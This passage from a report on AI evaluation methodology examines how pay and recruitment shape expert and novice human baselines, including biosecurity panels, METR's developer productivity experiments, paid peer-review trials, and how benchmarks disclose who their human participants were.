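Tests like this lose part of their value quickly. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of its knowledge tests, including one that covers knowledge only a handful of specialists have. A new set of difficult questions might still show which of two models knows more, but evaluators can no longer use it to rule out dangerous knowledge by showing that models do worse than experts. Evaluators now need experts more for judging long pieces of work and designing laboratory trials.

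### Expert panels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's September 2026 system card describes several smaller panels. For a test on correcting published laboratory procedures, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. For the test based on unpublished procedures, scientists wrote up 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 other scientists with doctorates answered the questions.

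In both cases, OpenAI set its warning threshold at the score of the 80th-percentile expert. With 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score, so one or two strong recruits can move the threshold. On the test with 19 experts, the threshold was 54%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 45% even when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. This was the only one of four tests in this group where the model stayed below the threshold. It would have reached the threshold here too if the fourth- and fifth-best experts had scored nine points lower.

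Another test uses the experts' most common answer as its baseline, which scores 80%. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because a group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's. This method lets an organiser with a small panel set a demanding baseline without recruiting stronger experts, but describing the result as an individual expert's performance would be misleading.

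OpenAI also asked 14 outside experts where to set thresholds for three new tests of biological design. A survey takes much less of an expert's time than a test, so it can reach people who would never accept 20 hours of work. But it only collects opinions about what would be worrying, without measuring what people can do. OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set.

Anthropic used a 16-hour exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 to test whether an organiser needs specialists. It paired each of five biologists with someone skilled in using language models and asked the teams to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants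 thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

The specialists still noticed things the model missed, such as a drawback of combining several resistance genes. In a separate exercise, Anthropic had some of its science fellows try red teaming for the first time. Their plans were only marginally feasible, and they found they needed their own subject knowledge to get useful answers. Generalists with AI can apparently do a good deal of the work, but someone still has to know the field well enough to catch errors.

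In their accounts of these exercises, both companies report how many people took part and roughly how qualified they were, but not what the experts were paid. Readers therefore can't tell whether the rate was high enough to attract the best candidates.

### Paying novices to work in a laboratory

Laboratory trials need less experienced recruits. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial by Hong and colleagues, wanted people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

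Hong and colleagues report that participants received hourly pay and a completion bonus, but not how much. Active Site's later advertisements give a good idea of the amounts. For a study from June to August 2026, its *Summer Humanities Fellow* role paid $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230–2,400. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks, so they could earn about $4,200 in hourly pay and up to $6,600 in total. Active Site looked for people with humanities degrees and told them they would work either with or without AI for the whole project and get no technical help from staff.

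The same organisation, under its earlier name of Panoplia Laboratories, offered a different bonus for its *Molecular Biology Technician* role, which paid $30 an hour for six weeks, plus $1,000 only if the technician completed the tasks. That bonus would be a weak incentive in a trial as hard as the one in 2025, in which nine of 153 people completed the core sequence, because it would be worth about $59 on average. Hourly pay and a bonus for staying to the end are better suited to keeping people in the laboratory, and the 2025 participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

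At $26.25 an hour, participants' attendance in 2025 would have cost about $594,000, less than a third of the trial's total cost of $1.9 million. METR considers money a smaller obstacle to such trials than staffing, especially finding people who are good at running operations. A team of four worked on the trial for over a year. Before the first session, they had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit all the participants.

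The trial also needed experts, none of whom did lab work. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and decided whether the results were safe to publish. A separate committee of three judged which participants had attended enough sessions to be included in one of the analyses, without knowing who had used AI.

The experts were much less reliable at predicting how novices would do. The organisers planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with AI to complete the core sequence. Outside specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second. The actual results were 6.6% and 5.2%. The organisers had also expected growing cells to be hard, but it was much easier than they thought. People who have done laboratory work for years may have forgotten which parts are difficult, so a pilot with novices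 is a better guide than an expert's estimate.

The mistake left the trial too small. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Their hourly pay alone would total about $2.5 million. Measuring progress through intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues also did, is a cheaper way to get useful evidence from people who don't finish.

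METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and notes that adding another AI model is simple once participants are in place. This saves on fixed costs, but dividing 153 people among three groups instead of two would leave only 51 in each, so the organiser would need to recruit more people to keep the same precision.

### Government contracts

Governments usually buy biological evaluations from organisations, which then find the experts. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put a contract for chemical and biological evaluations out to tender, worth an estimated £950,000. The supplier has to write questions and scoring guides, provide expert baselines, grade answers and support studies of how much AI helps people with biology.

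According to the award notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the supplier would subcontract 9% of the work, for laboratory studies. That is about £85,500. The notices do not list the experts' pay. If half of the £950,000 went to experts at £75 an hour, it would pay for about 6,300 hours.

DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* notice describes a separate contract for a short laboratory study of whether language models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. The *AI Safety Institute* page on Stotles, a site that tracks public contracts, lists its value as £210,281, far less than the Active Site trial cost. Stotles also lists two earlier government awards, £289,800 for biology benchmarks and £220,000 for a platform and recruitment for an uplift study, and the second suggests that finding participants can be a substantial contract in itself.

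The European Union's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, also buys technical help through public tenders. The practical way for an individual virologist to get this work is to contact the companies and non-profits that bid.

Tenders can push down experts' pay without anyone intending it. AISI's award notice lists price as the award criterion, although the original tender said there were others. A supplier that competes on price can save money by replacing experienced virologists with recent graduates, unless the contract specifies who counts as an expert. Buyers should set minimum qualifications and require the supplier to report what it paid the experts.

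### When money doesn't bring the right people

Secrecy or citizenship rules can keep candidates away, but much of the work may not need to be sensitive. The 2025 laboratory trial used a harmless virus to represent the steps in making a dangerous one, so Active Site could recruit through ordinary advertisements. AISI bases all of its biological evaluations on peaceful applications. One of OpenAI's new tests uses viruses that infect bacteria. These substitutes provide less direct evidence about weapons, but they greatly widen the pool of candidates, and the organiser can reserve the remaining sensitive work for a few vetted people.

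If employers make it hard to hire experts directly, the organiser can contract with the university or institute instead. The expert then does the work as part of their job, and the institution can settle questions about confidential information in advance. Negotiating the contract may take months, so this approach suits organisers who expect to need the same people repeatedly. For shorter projects, sessions of three or four hours a week would let more senior people take part.

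Organizations that evaluate models regularly may do better to employ experts than to hire contractors, as SecureBio does for its open-ended testing of models. If a staff virologist costs $180,000 a year, including benefits, and a contractor costs $160 an hour through a marketplace, the employee is cheaper for more than about 1,125 hours of work a year, or 22 a week. The organization also has to vet an employee only once, and someone who has tested five models can compare them. But a small permanent team may develop shared blind spots, so occasional outside reviewers are still worth paying for.

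Another option is to give most of the work to generalists and have a specialist check it. Anthropic's crop exercise suggests that this can work for research plans. It is riskier when the generalists rely on the same model they are evaluating, because they may repeat its mistakes and then rate its help highly. The specialist should therefore review a random sample of the work as well as the parts the generalists found difficult.

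Some reluctant experts may agree if the organiser protects their reputation. A letter on the organisation's letterhead can explain the purpose of the work to an expert's employer, and each expert can choose to be credited publicly or remain anonymous. The organiser should still record every expert's qualifications and role, which will also help it meet STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models.

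If none of this produces the right panel, the organiser has to change the claim. Six microbiologists who have never worked with viruses can't show that a model falls short of a leading virologist, even if each was paid $300 an hour, but the organiser can still report what microbiologists think of the model's answers.

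## How the level of pay changes who takes part

A higher rate can attract more experts and change which experts take part. In an evaluation, the second effect often matters more. Twenty engineers who join for $60 an hour may differ from 20 who join for $150 in skill, seniority and reliance on AI, and any of these differences could change the result.

### Elasticity of supply

The elasticity of supply measures how strongly the number of willing people responds to pay, and it determines how much each extra recruit costs. Suppose an organiser invites 100 qualified engineers to do 20 hours of work each, and 40 accept at $100 an hour. If 44 would accept at $120, a 20% rise in pay brings in 10% more people, so the elasticity is 0.5.

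The total bill rises from $80,000 to $105,600, because the first 40 people also get the higher rate. The four extra engineers therefore cost $6,400 each, or $320 per hour worked. For a small rise in pay, one more hour costs w(1 + 1/η), where w is the hourly rate and η is the elasticity. An extra hour costs three times the hourly rate if the elasticity is 0.5, and would cost 11 times the hourly rate at the elasticity of 0.1 that Dube and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk.

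Inviting ten more engineers at $100 would also bring in about four people, but would cost only $8,000. Raising the rate is an expensive way to fill places as long as there are qualified people left to invite.

It can still be worthwhile if it brings in different people. Suppose that 30 of the 100 engineers are senior:

| Group | Invited | Accept at $100 | Accept at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineers | 30 | 5 | 9 |
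| Other engineers | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 44 |

The overall elasticity of 0.5 combines an elasticity of 4 for senior engineers with zero for the others. Ten more invitations at $100 would bring in half a senior engineer on average, so an organiser who needs senior people should raise the rate instead. But a higher rate may mislead an organiser who wants to know how long a task takes ordinary professionals, because the extra senior engineers may make the task look shorter.

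These numbers are invented, but METR has paid software developers two very different rates for much the same experiment.

### METR's experiment at $150 an hour

For their 2025 experiment, Becker and colleagues wanted developers who knew their code extremely well. They recruited contributors to popular open-source projects through their professional networks, online forums and public GitHub profiles, excluding those who had made fewer than five changes in the previous three months. Fifty-one people filled in an interest form. The researchers kept about 20 who had enough experience and were available. Several of those dropped out early for unrelated reasons, leaving 16 participants.

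Developers chose tasks they already wanted to do on their own projects, worked whenever they liked and received $150 an hour for up to about 40 hours. A developer who would have done the same work unpaid could earn up to about $6,000 while giving up little except the freedom to decide when to use AI.

For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. They spent about 490 hours in total, based on the 143 hours of screen recordings that the researchers reviewed, which covered 29% of their time. At $150 an hour, that work cost about $74,000.

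### The follow-up at $50 an hour

In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer AI tools and cut the pay to $50 an hour. It had 57 developers, of whom 10 had taken part before. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report separate results for the two groups:

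| Group | Hourly pay | Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | $150 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | $50 | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | $50 | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

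The lower rate made a larger study affordable, and the follow-up covered more than 800 tasks. If they averaged two hours, as in the first experiment, the developers' time cost about $80,000, close to the cost of the first experiment. At $150 an hour, it would have cost about $240,000.

Ten of the 16 developers worked for METR again when the pay fell from $150 to $50. If METR invited all 16, and all of them would have returned for $150, the elasticity of participation with respect to pay would be log(10/16) ÷ log(50/150), or about 0.4. The true figure is probably lower, since some people would have been too busy whatever the pay. With only 16 people, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.9. As a rough guide, the estimate suggests that people who have already enjoyed a study, and who are paid for work they want to do anyway, don't respond very strongly to the rate.

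METR nevertheless considers the follow-up's results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

METR thinks the lower pay probably contributed to these selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. But based on its interviews and surveys, it concludes that the effects arose mainly because developers now expected AI to help them much more.

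### How low pay and reluctance combine

The lower rate could matter because joining the study can add work. Suppose a developer plans to do a task anyway, and it takes a hours with AI and h hours without. Outside the study, the developer uses AI and spends a hours. In the study, a coin toss decides whether AI is allowed, so the developer expects to spend (a + h) ÷ 2 hours, all paid. On average, (h − a) ÷ 2 of those hours are extra work.

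If the study pays w an hour and the developer values an hour of their time at v, submitting the task is worthwhile when:

w ÷ v > (s − 1) ÷ (s + 1)

Here s is h ÷ a, the number of times faster the developer expects to be with AI. For someone who values their time at $100 an hour, the lowest acceptable rates are:

| Expected speed with AI | Lowest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast (24% less time) | $14 |
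| 2 times as fast | $33 |
| 3 times as fast | $50 |
| 10 times as fast | $82 |

In early 2025, when developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, even $50 an hour would have been ample. But in a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). For a developer with that belief, $50 an hour is only just enough on a typical task and too little on the tasks where AI helps most, while $150 would be enough on every task.

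The model supports METR's view that rising expectations did more than the pay cut, since the cut alone would not have led anyone to withhold tasks in early 2025. But it also suggests that nobody could divide the selection neatly between the two causes, because a low rate does little harm when people expect little from AI, and high expectations do much less harm when the rate is high. A developer who tells an interviewer "I don't want to work without AI" may be willing to do so for more than $50.

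Some people also dislike unaided work for reasons other than lost time. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who feel this way would need more than the amounts in the table, and a few might refuse no matter how much they were offered.

METR's data cannot show how many developers would have joined for $150, because the pay, the AI tools and the pool of developers all changed between the two experiments. An organiser could find out by randomly offering $50 or $150 in each invitation. About 95 invitations at each rate would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 60%. After counting the replies, the organiser could pay the higher rate to everyone who joined, so that nobody earns less for the same work. Offering some people in each group a version of the study without an AI ban would show how much of the reluctance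 comes from the ban, but would take more invitations.

### Which way the result is biased

METR believes that the follow-up probably understates how much AI speeds developers up, because the missing people and tasks are those AI was expected to help most. For example, if AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40 of the same length, the true average saving is 23%. The measured saving falls to about 16% if developers withhold half of the 40 tasks, and to 5% if they withhold all of them.

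Unfinished work could add to this bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If they left the longest of these tasks unfinished, work without AI would look faster than it was.

It is harder to tell which way other problems might skew the results. Developers who used several AI agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and found it difficult to report how long each task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with and without AI, for example by writing more documentation in one condition.

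The direction of any bias from pay alone is also unclear. A rate of $50 is most likely to deter developers with well-paid alternatives. They might be heavy users of AI who would have shown large time savings, or unusually skilled programmers who gain less from AI than others. METR's reason for treating its estimate as a lower bound therefore applies to developers' reluctance to work without AI, but much less clearly to the pay cut.

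METR notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the developers METR missed include the most active users of AI, whom forecasters may care about most.

Two such experiments could easily produce different results even if pay stayed the same. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the result assuming that effects vary between experiments as much as they do between medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, a repeat could show anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase. The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is well within that range, so it is weak evidence about the effect of either better AI or lower pay.

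### Studies that ask less of participants

METR proposed six ways to continue measuring productivity. Three of them are still experiments, and each would change who is willing to take part:

- **Shorter, more intensive experiments**, possibly at higher rates, would ask people to go without AI for less time.
- **Fixed tasks**, chosen by the researchers, would stop developers from withholding the tasks on which AI helps most.
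- **Assigning each developer to one condition**, with AI for every task or for none, would also reduce the problem of withheld tasks. But it would make recruitment harder, because nobody would want to risk being assigned to work entirely without AI. It would also make the estimates less precise.

The other three are questionnaires, data on how developers already use AI, and tests in which AI agents work alone. None requires anyone to work without AI, so they are cheaper, but they have other weaknesses.

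METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to analyse 5,305 records of work that seven METR technical staff had done with Claude Code, a programming agent, and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time actually spent suggested that the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. The method needs no recruitment, but seven employees of one organisation are a narrow sample, and the unaided times are a model's estimates, not measurements.

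Questionnaires can reach many more people. In the May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. Another reason is that participants in the first developer experiment believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

In METR's November 2026 pilot, the eight-hour comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, everyone did the same task with an AI model assigned at random. This design avoids both of the main problems in the follow-up. METR estimated that people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Because this estimate compares two models, it can't be used to update the 19% slowdown, which came from comparing AI with no AI.

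Pay probably matters more for recruitment in a fixed-task study. In the developer experiments, even $50 an hour was a bonus for work that people had planned to do anyway. Someone who spends eight hours on a stranger's script gets little from it except the money, so the rate has to make it worth giving up whatever else they could do that day. High rates are affordable in short studies. Paying ten people $150 an hour instead of $50 for eight hours adds $8,000 to the budget, compared with about $160,000 for the follow-up's 800 tasks.

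*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes running a regular uplift study on each new model, using 50 fixed tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. Evaluators would compare these times with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI, so nobody would have to work unaided. The post estimates that each study would cost about $10,000, or $200 an hour, and suggests that the cost could be ten times higher with experts in fields such as AI research or cybersecurity.

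That would be $2,000 an hour, five times the $400 advertised for civil rights attorneys, so the higher figure looks pessimistic. Having two or three people do each task, as the post also suggests, would double or triple the cost of either version.

### What happened when a medical journal paid reviewers

Academic journals provide some of the best direct evidence on how experts respond to pay. Before publishing a paper, a journal asks specialists to review it, usually without pay. The work is similar to grading, since reviewers read something long and technical and write a reasoned judgement of it.

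Cotton, Alam and colleagues, in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, tested payment at *Critical Care Medicine*, a journal for specialists in intensive care. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated between two-week periods in which it offered reviewers $250 and periods in which it offered nothing. The results, published in 2025, covered 715 invitations:

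| Outcome | No payment | $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted | 144 (47.8%) | 218 (52.7%) |
| Completed a review | 127 (42.2%) | 206 (49.8%) |
| Typical time to complete a review | 12 days | 11 days |

The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance, but the difference in completed reviews was statistically significant. Part of the gain came from people being more likely to finish after accepting. About 94% of those who accepted with payment completed the review, compared with 88% of those who accepted without it. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference summary of the trial, reports a median quality score of 75 out of 100 in both groups.

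Without payment, 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews, so the offer brought in roughly 31 more. The journal paid for all 206 reviews, spending $51,500 in total, or more than $1,600 for each additional review. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. Interviewed in *Peer review in the spotlight* (Chagas, 2025), Cotton said the benefits were probably too small to justify the cost for most journals, though payment could be useful in a crisis such as a pandemic.

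One likely reason for the weak response is that $250 is not much money for these people. It covers less than two hours at the median US physician's wage of about $130 an hour. A reviewer who took five hours would earn $50 an hour, which most physicians would consider a token of thanks rather than pay for their work.

The trial is a good guide to what happens when an evaluator offers busy specialists a small flat fee for a few hours of judgement. A few more will accept than if the work were unpaid, they will be somewhat more likely to finish, and the quality of their work will stay about the same. The trial is much less useful for predicting the effect of raising pay from $100 to $150 an hour for 20 hours of work. It can't provide an elasticity, because the percentage increase from zero pay is undefined. Reviewers also had reasons to help that an anonymous grader lacks, such as loyalty to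 a journal in their field.

Another journal, *Biology Open*, paid $284 per review and received reviews in 4.6 business days, compared with 38 days for unpaid ones, according to Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*. Its fee was only $34 higher than that of *Critical Care Medicine*, so the money alone probably doesn't explain why *Biology Open* saved weeks and *Critical Care Medicine* saved a day. How each journal chose reviewers and what it asked them to promise may have mattered more.

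Researchers often pay physicians to answer surveys too, but those studies are even less relevant to long evaluations. A physician can answer a questionnaire between two patients, so a payment that raises the response rate may not persuade the same physician to give up three evenings. In AI evaluation, these surveys most closely resemble short surveys of experts, like the one OpenAI used to set thresholds for its biology tests.

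### Payment and goodwill

In theory, offering pay can also put people off. Someone who would gladly do a favour for a good cause may lose interest when offered $50, because the favour now looks like a badly paid job. Economists call this the crowding out of intrinsic motivation.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, looked for this effect among 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. They randomly assigned the referees to four groups:

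- One group had six weeks to submit a report.
- Another had four weeks.
- Another had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline.
- The last group learned that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

Cash made referees faster, especially in the last week before the deadline, and Chetty and colleagues found no sign that it displaced their intrinsic motivation. The shorter deadline also reduced review times substantially, at no cost. None of the changes had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports.

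The medical trial is also evidence that the offer of $250 did not put many reviewers off. Acceptance was five percentage points higher with the offer and, allowing for chance, the offer is unlikely to have lowered acceptance by more than about three points.

Both studies involved modest payments to people with a strong professional custom of reviewing for free, so crowding out should be easiest to see in these groups. The risk is lower for evaluators, because most of their contractors expect to be paid. It is greatest for small favours, such as a half-hour call with a senior virologist. In those cases, the organiser can offer a proper fee and let the expert decline it or give it to their laboratory.

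An invitation can appeal to both an interest in the research and a desire for money. METR offered $150 an hour in the advertisement for its first developer experiment, but it also explained why measuring AI's effect on research matters and suggested that developers might like to know whether AI speeds them up. An organiser who wants work back sooner should try setting an earlier deadline before raising the rate.

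### Competition from AI developers

AI developers buy far more expert time than evaluators do. METR's original time-horizon study used 2,529 hours in total. Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, which buys about that many hours every 80 minutes. Evaluators buy too little to influence rates in this market, so they mostly have to accept them.

Whether this spending draws experts away probably depends on how scarce they are. People at Mercor averaged about four paid hours a week in late 2025, which suggests that many people on marketplaces have time to spare. They can take on an evaluation without giving up other work. But AI developers have offered condensed matter physicists $170 an hour. An evaluator who offers one of these physicists $100 an hour for 20 hours of work is asking them to give up $1,400. The physicists with the most offers are likely to refuse first, and they may well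 be the best ones.

Training work also helps evaluators, because it has taught thousands of specialists to write problems and grade answers and has given marketplaces a reason to find and vet such specialists.

Chetty and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on competition for experts' time. Referees who worked faster for one journal did not review more slowly for others, so the extra effort apparently came from elsewhere in their week. The same may be true of an expert who spends an evening grading answers. It is much less likely for someone with a full-time job who has promised an AI developer 20 hours a week, because few people with full-time jobs have that many hours to spare.

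Non-profits and governments can rarely outbid other employers for experts, but they can offer things that an AI training project usually can't. METR paid developers to improve their own software at times that suited them. Academic groups can offer co-authorship. Government institutes that test models before release can offer experts an early look at those models and a chance to influence how safely companies release them.

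These benefits appeal most to people who already care about the subject, so they also affect who takes part. The organiser can estimate their value by asking people who accepted what other work they turned down and what it paid. If the physicists who join had all been offered $170 an hour elsewhere, the benefits are worth at least $70 an hour to them. If none of them had another offer, the benefits may be attracting people nobody else wanted to hire.

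### More applicants or more qualified applicants

A high advertised rate attracts everyone who would like the money, including many people who can't do the work. Suppose that doubling the rate from $60 to $120 triples the number of applicants but only doubles the number who are qualified. The organiser's screening test passes 90% of qualified people and 10% of the rest:

| | At $60 an hour | At $120 an hour |
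|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants | 20 | 40 |
| Qualified people who pass | 18 | 36 |
| Unqualified people who pass | 8 | 26 |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 69% | 58% |

The higher rate attracts twice as many good applicants, but they make up a smaller share of those who pass. Screening also costs three times as much, rising from $5,000 to $15,000 if every applicant takes a half-hour test paid at $100 an hour.

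A second test can solve the problem. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, giving it to the 62 people who passed the first test at the $120 rate would leave about 32 qualified people and 3 unqualified. An organiser who raises the rate should therefore also budget for stricter screening, while keeping the standard at the level the claim requires.

Personal invitations avoid much of the work of screening unsuitable applicants, because the organiser checks people's qualifications before mentioning the pay. For its first developer experiment, METR concentrated on active contributors to popular projects, yet fewer than half of the 51 people who expressed interest were both experienced enough and available. An open advertisement at $150 an hour would probably have drawn many more replies, with a much smaller share from suitable people.

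Another option is to include a test in the advertisement. On 3Blue1Brown's *METR* page, aimed at the audience of a popular mathematics channel, METR invites visitors to speed up a small program that runs on graphics chips. Most people who don't know where to start will give up on their own, and those who do well have shown a relevant skill before METR spends anything on interviews. The challenge also deters capable people who have no time for unpaid puzzles, so it works better for recruiting enthusiastic early-career engineers than busy specialists.

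Whichever method an organiser uses, the useful measure is how many people accept the offer and meet the written definition of an expert. If a higher rate brings in more applications but no more of these experts, the extra money is better spent on finding more suitable people to invite.

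## Checking independence and disclosure in a published result

To judge a claim that an AI model matches or falls short of experts, a reader needs to know who the experts were, how hard they tried and who paid for the comparison. Weak or careless experts make a model look more capable than it is, which helps a developer advertise the model but exaggerates the risk in a test for dangerous knowledge. A developer that wants to show a model is safe to release therefore benefits from an unusually strong panel.

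Many reports leave out even basic conditions of human testing. In Kang and colleagues' audit of image benchmarks, only one of the 49 reports with a human baseline stated a time limit for participants.

### What reporting standards require

The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues covers how clearly a developer describes a chemical or biological test, not how good the test is, so an honest description of a weak baseline can still earn full credit. It has three criteria for human baselines:

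| Topic | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number of participants, their fields, and their education or experience | How the organisers recruited them, and any likely bias in recruitment |
| Results | A suitable summary of human scores | Margin of error, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the organisers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

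All of this has to be in the developer's own report, even if another organisation ran the baseline. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts.

Pay appears only in the last row, as an example of how to motivate people. A developer could apparently earn full credit by describing a bonus without giving the hourly rate. The standard's sample text does give a rate of $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus $50–200 for high scores. None of the criteria mentions drop-outs or who funded the baseline.

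McCaslin and colleagues repeatedly cite a 2025 checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues. They say Wei and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many people a study needs, because small samples often make baselines unreliable. Organisers should also guard against selection bias when recruiting, and give people enough time, suitable tools and a good reason to try hard. If organisers give people a shortened test to save money, the scores may no longer be comparable with the model's.

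The Association for Computational Linguistics has a checklist that is more direct about pay. According to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), the association asks authors to describe recruitment and compensation and to address whether the pay was adequate. The question is mainly about treating participants fairly, but the answer also helps readers judge who is likely to have taken part.

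*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### Two expert baselines, line by line

STREAM's questions are useful well beyond chemistry and biology. M2-Verify is a benchmark in which a model decides whether a scientific figure and its caption support a claim. For SciPredict, models predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M2-Verify*, and Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, both describe their participants as experts, but they disclose quite different things:

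| | M2-Verify | SciPredict |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 92 | Not stated |
| Qualifications | Graduate degrees in health or in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 74.4% doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees, 7.7% bachelor's degrees |
| Recruitment | Prolific; US residents with long records on the platform | Channel not stated; 33.3% from the US, 17.9% from Argentina, 15.4% from the UK |
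| Match to questions | Medicine or general science | By subfield, with a published list |
| Time spent | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay | $14 an hour on average | Not stated |
| Drop-outs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human result | Two people agreed on 65.4% of medical claims and 79.6% of others | About 20% of predictions correct |

*M2-Verify* paid an average of $14 an hour, which is less than half the hourly value of a first-year postdoc's stipend and about a ninth of the median US physician's hourly wage. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid fact-checkers on the same platform £15 an hour, roughly $20, without requiring a scientific degree.

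Low pay is a reason to check participants' skill, but it doesn't prove that they lack it. A nurse with a master's degree might answer questions carefully for $14 an hour. A practising radiologist is much less likely to, which matters because some of the medical claims are about CT scans. The participants had an average of about 2,500 approved submissions on Prolific, which suggests that they follow instructions well but is little evidence of medical knowledge. Better evidence would be their accuracy on claims that specialists had already checked, reported separately for doctors, nurses and others.

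People were also only loosely matched to questions. The general-science claims come from 16 fields, including astrophysics, economics and quantitative finance. But any graduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics was enough to judge them, so a chemist could have judged a figure about general relativity.

The larger problem is what the human result measures. Ansari and colleagues call the rate at which two people agreed a "realistic human baseline", but agreement is not accuracy. If each person has a chance a of being right about a two-way question, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

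agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 65.4% would then mean that each person was right about 78% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 77.5% on the medical claims, so the model and the experts may have been about equal, even though comparing its score with the 65.4% agreement rate would make the model look much better. The 78% is a rough estimate, because people could also answer that they couldn't verify a claim, and two people who share a misconception will agree without being right.

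When other participants saw the official answers to medical claims, they agreed 84.9% of the time. Ansari and colleagues attribute the higher figure to an easier task, but some participants may have deferred to the answer they were shown.

M2-Verify is therefore evidence that people with graduate degrees in roughly the right area often disagree about medical claims, but it can't show whether models match specialists.

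In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues disclose more about their participants' backgrounds but much less about the work the participants did. The percentages for degrees, fields and countries are consistent with 39 participants, but also with 78. The accuracy figures exactly match what one answer to each of the benchmark's 405 questions would produce: 47 correct out of 203 in biology, 26 out of 100 in physics and 9 out of 102 in chemistry. If each question was answered only once, the human score has a margin of error of at least four percentage points either way. The best model scored about 26%, so its lead over the experts could be partly luck.

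The experts' 8.8% score in chemistry looks suspiciously low. About 40% of SciPredict's questions are multiple choice, with three or four options. If chemistry has the same mix and each question has one right option, someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank would average 10–13%. Chemistry was the hardest subject for models on average, so the questions may just be difficult. But the experts could also have been badly matched to the questions or in a hurry, and a reader can't rule that out without knowing their hours and pay.

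The published list of specialisms gives some reason to worry about how well people were matched to subjects. It includes zoology for people assigned to high-energy physics and software engineering for people assigned to immunology. Some of these entries may be labelling errors or belong to people with several specialisms, but publishing the list at least lets readers see the problem and ask about it.

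Participants' accuracy is also good evidence that many of them took the work seriously. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. People who clicked at random would not have shown this pattern.

Sehwag and colleagues report that building the benchmark cost $336,000 and took 7,380 expert hours, or about $46 an hour. That figure covers the people who wrote and reviewed the questions, who were a separate group from the baseliners, and the total may include costs other than pay.

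### Fees, hours and people who left

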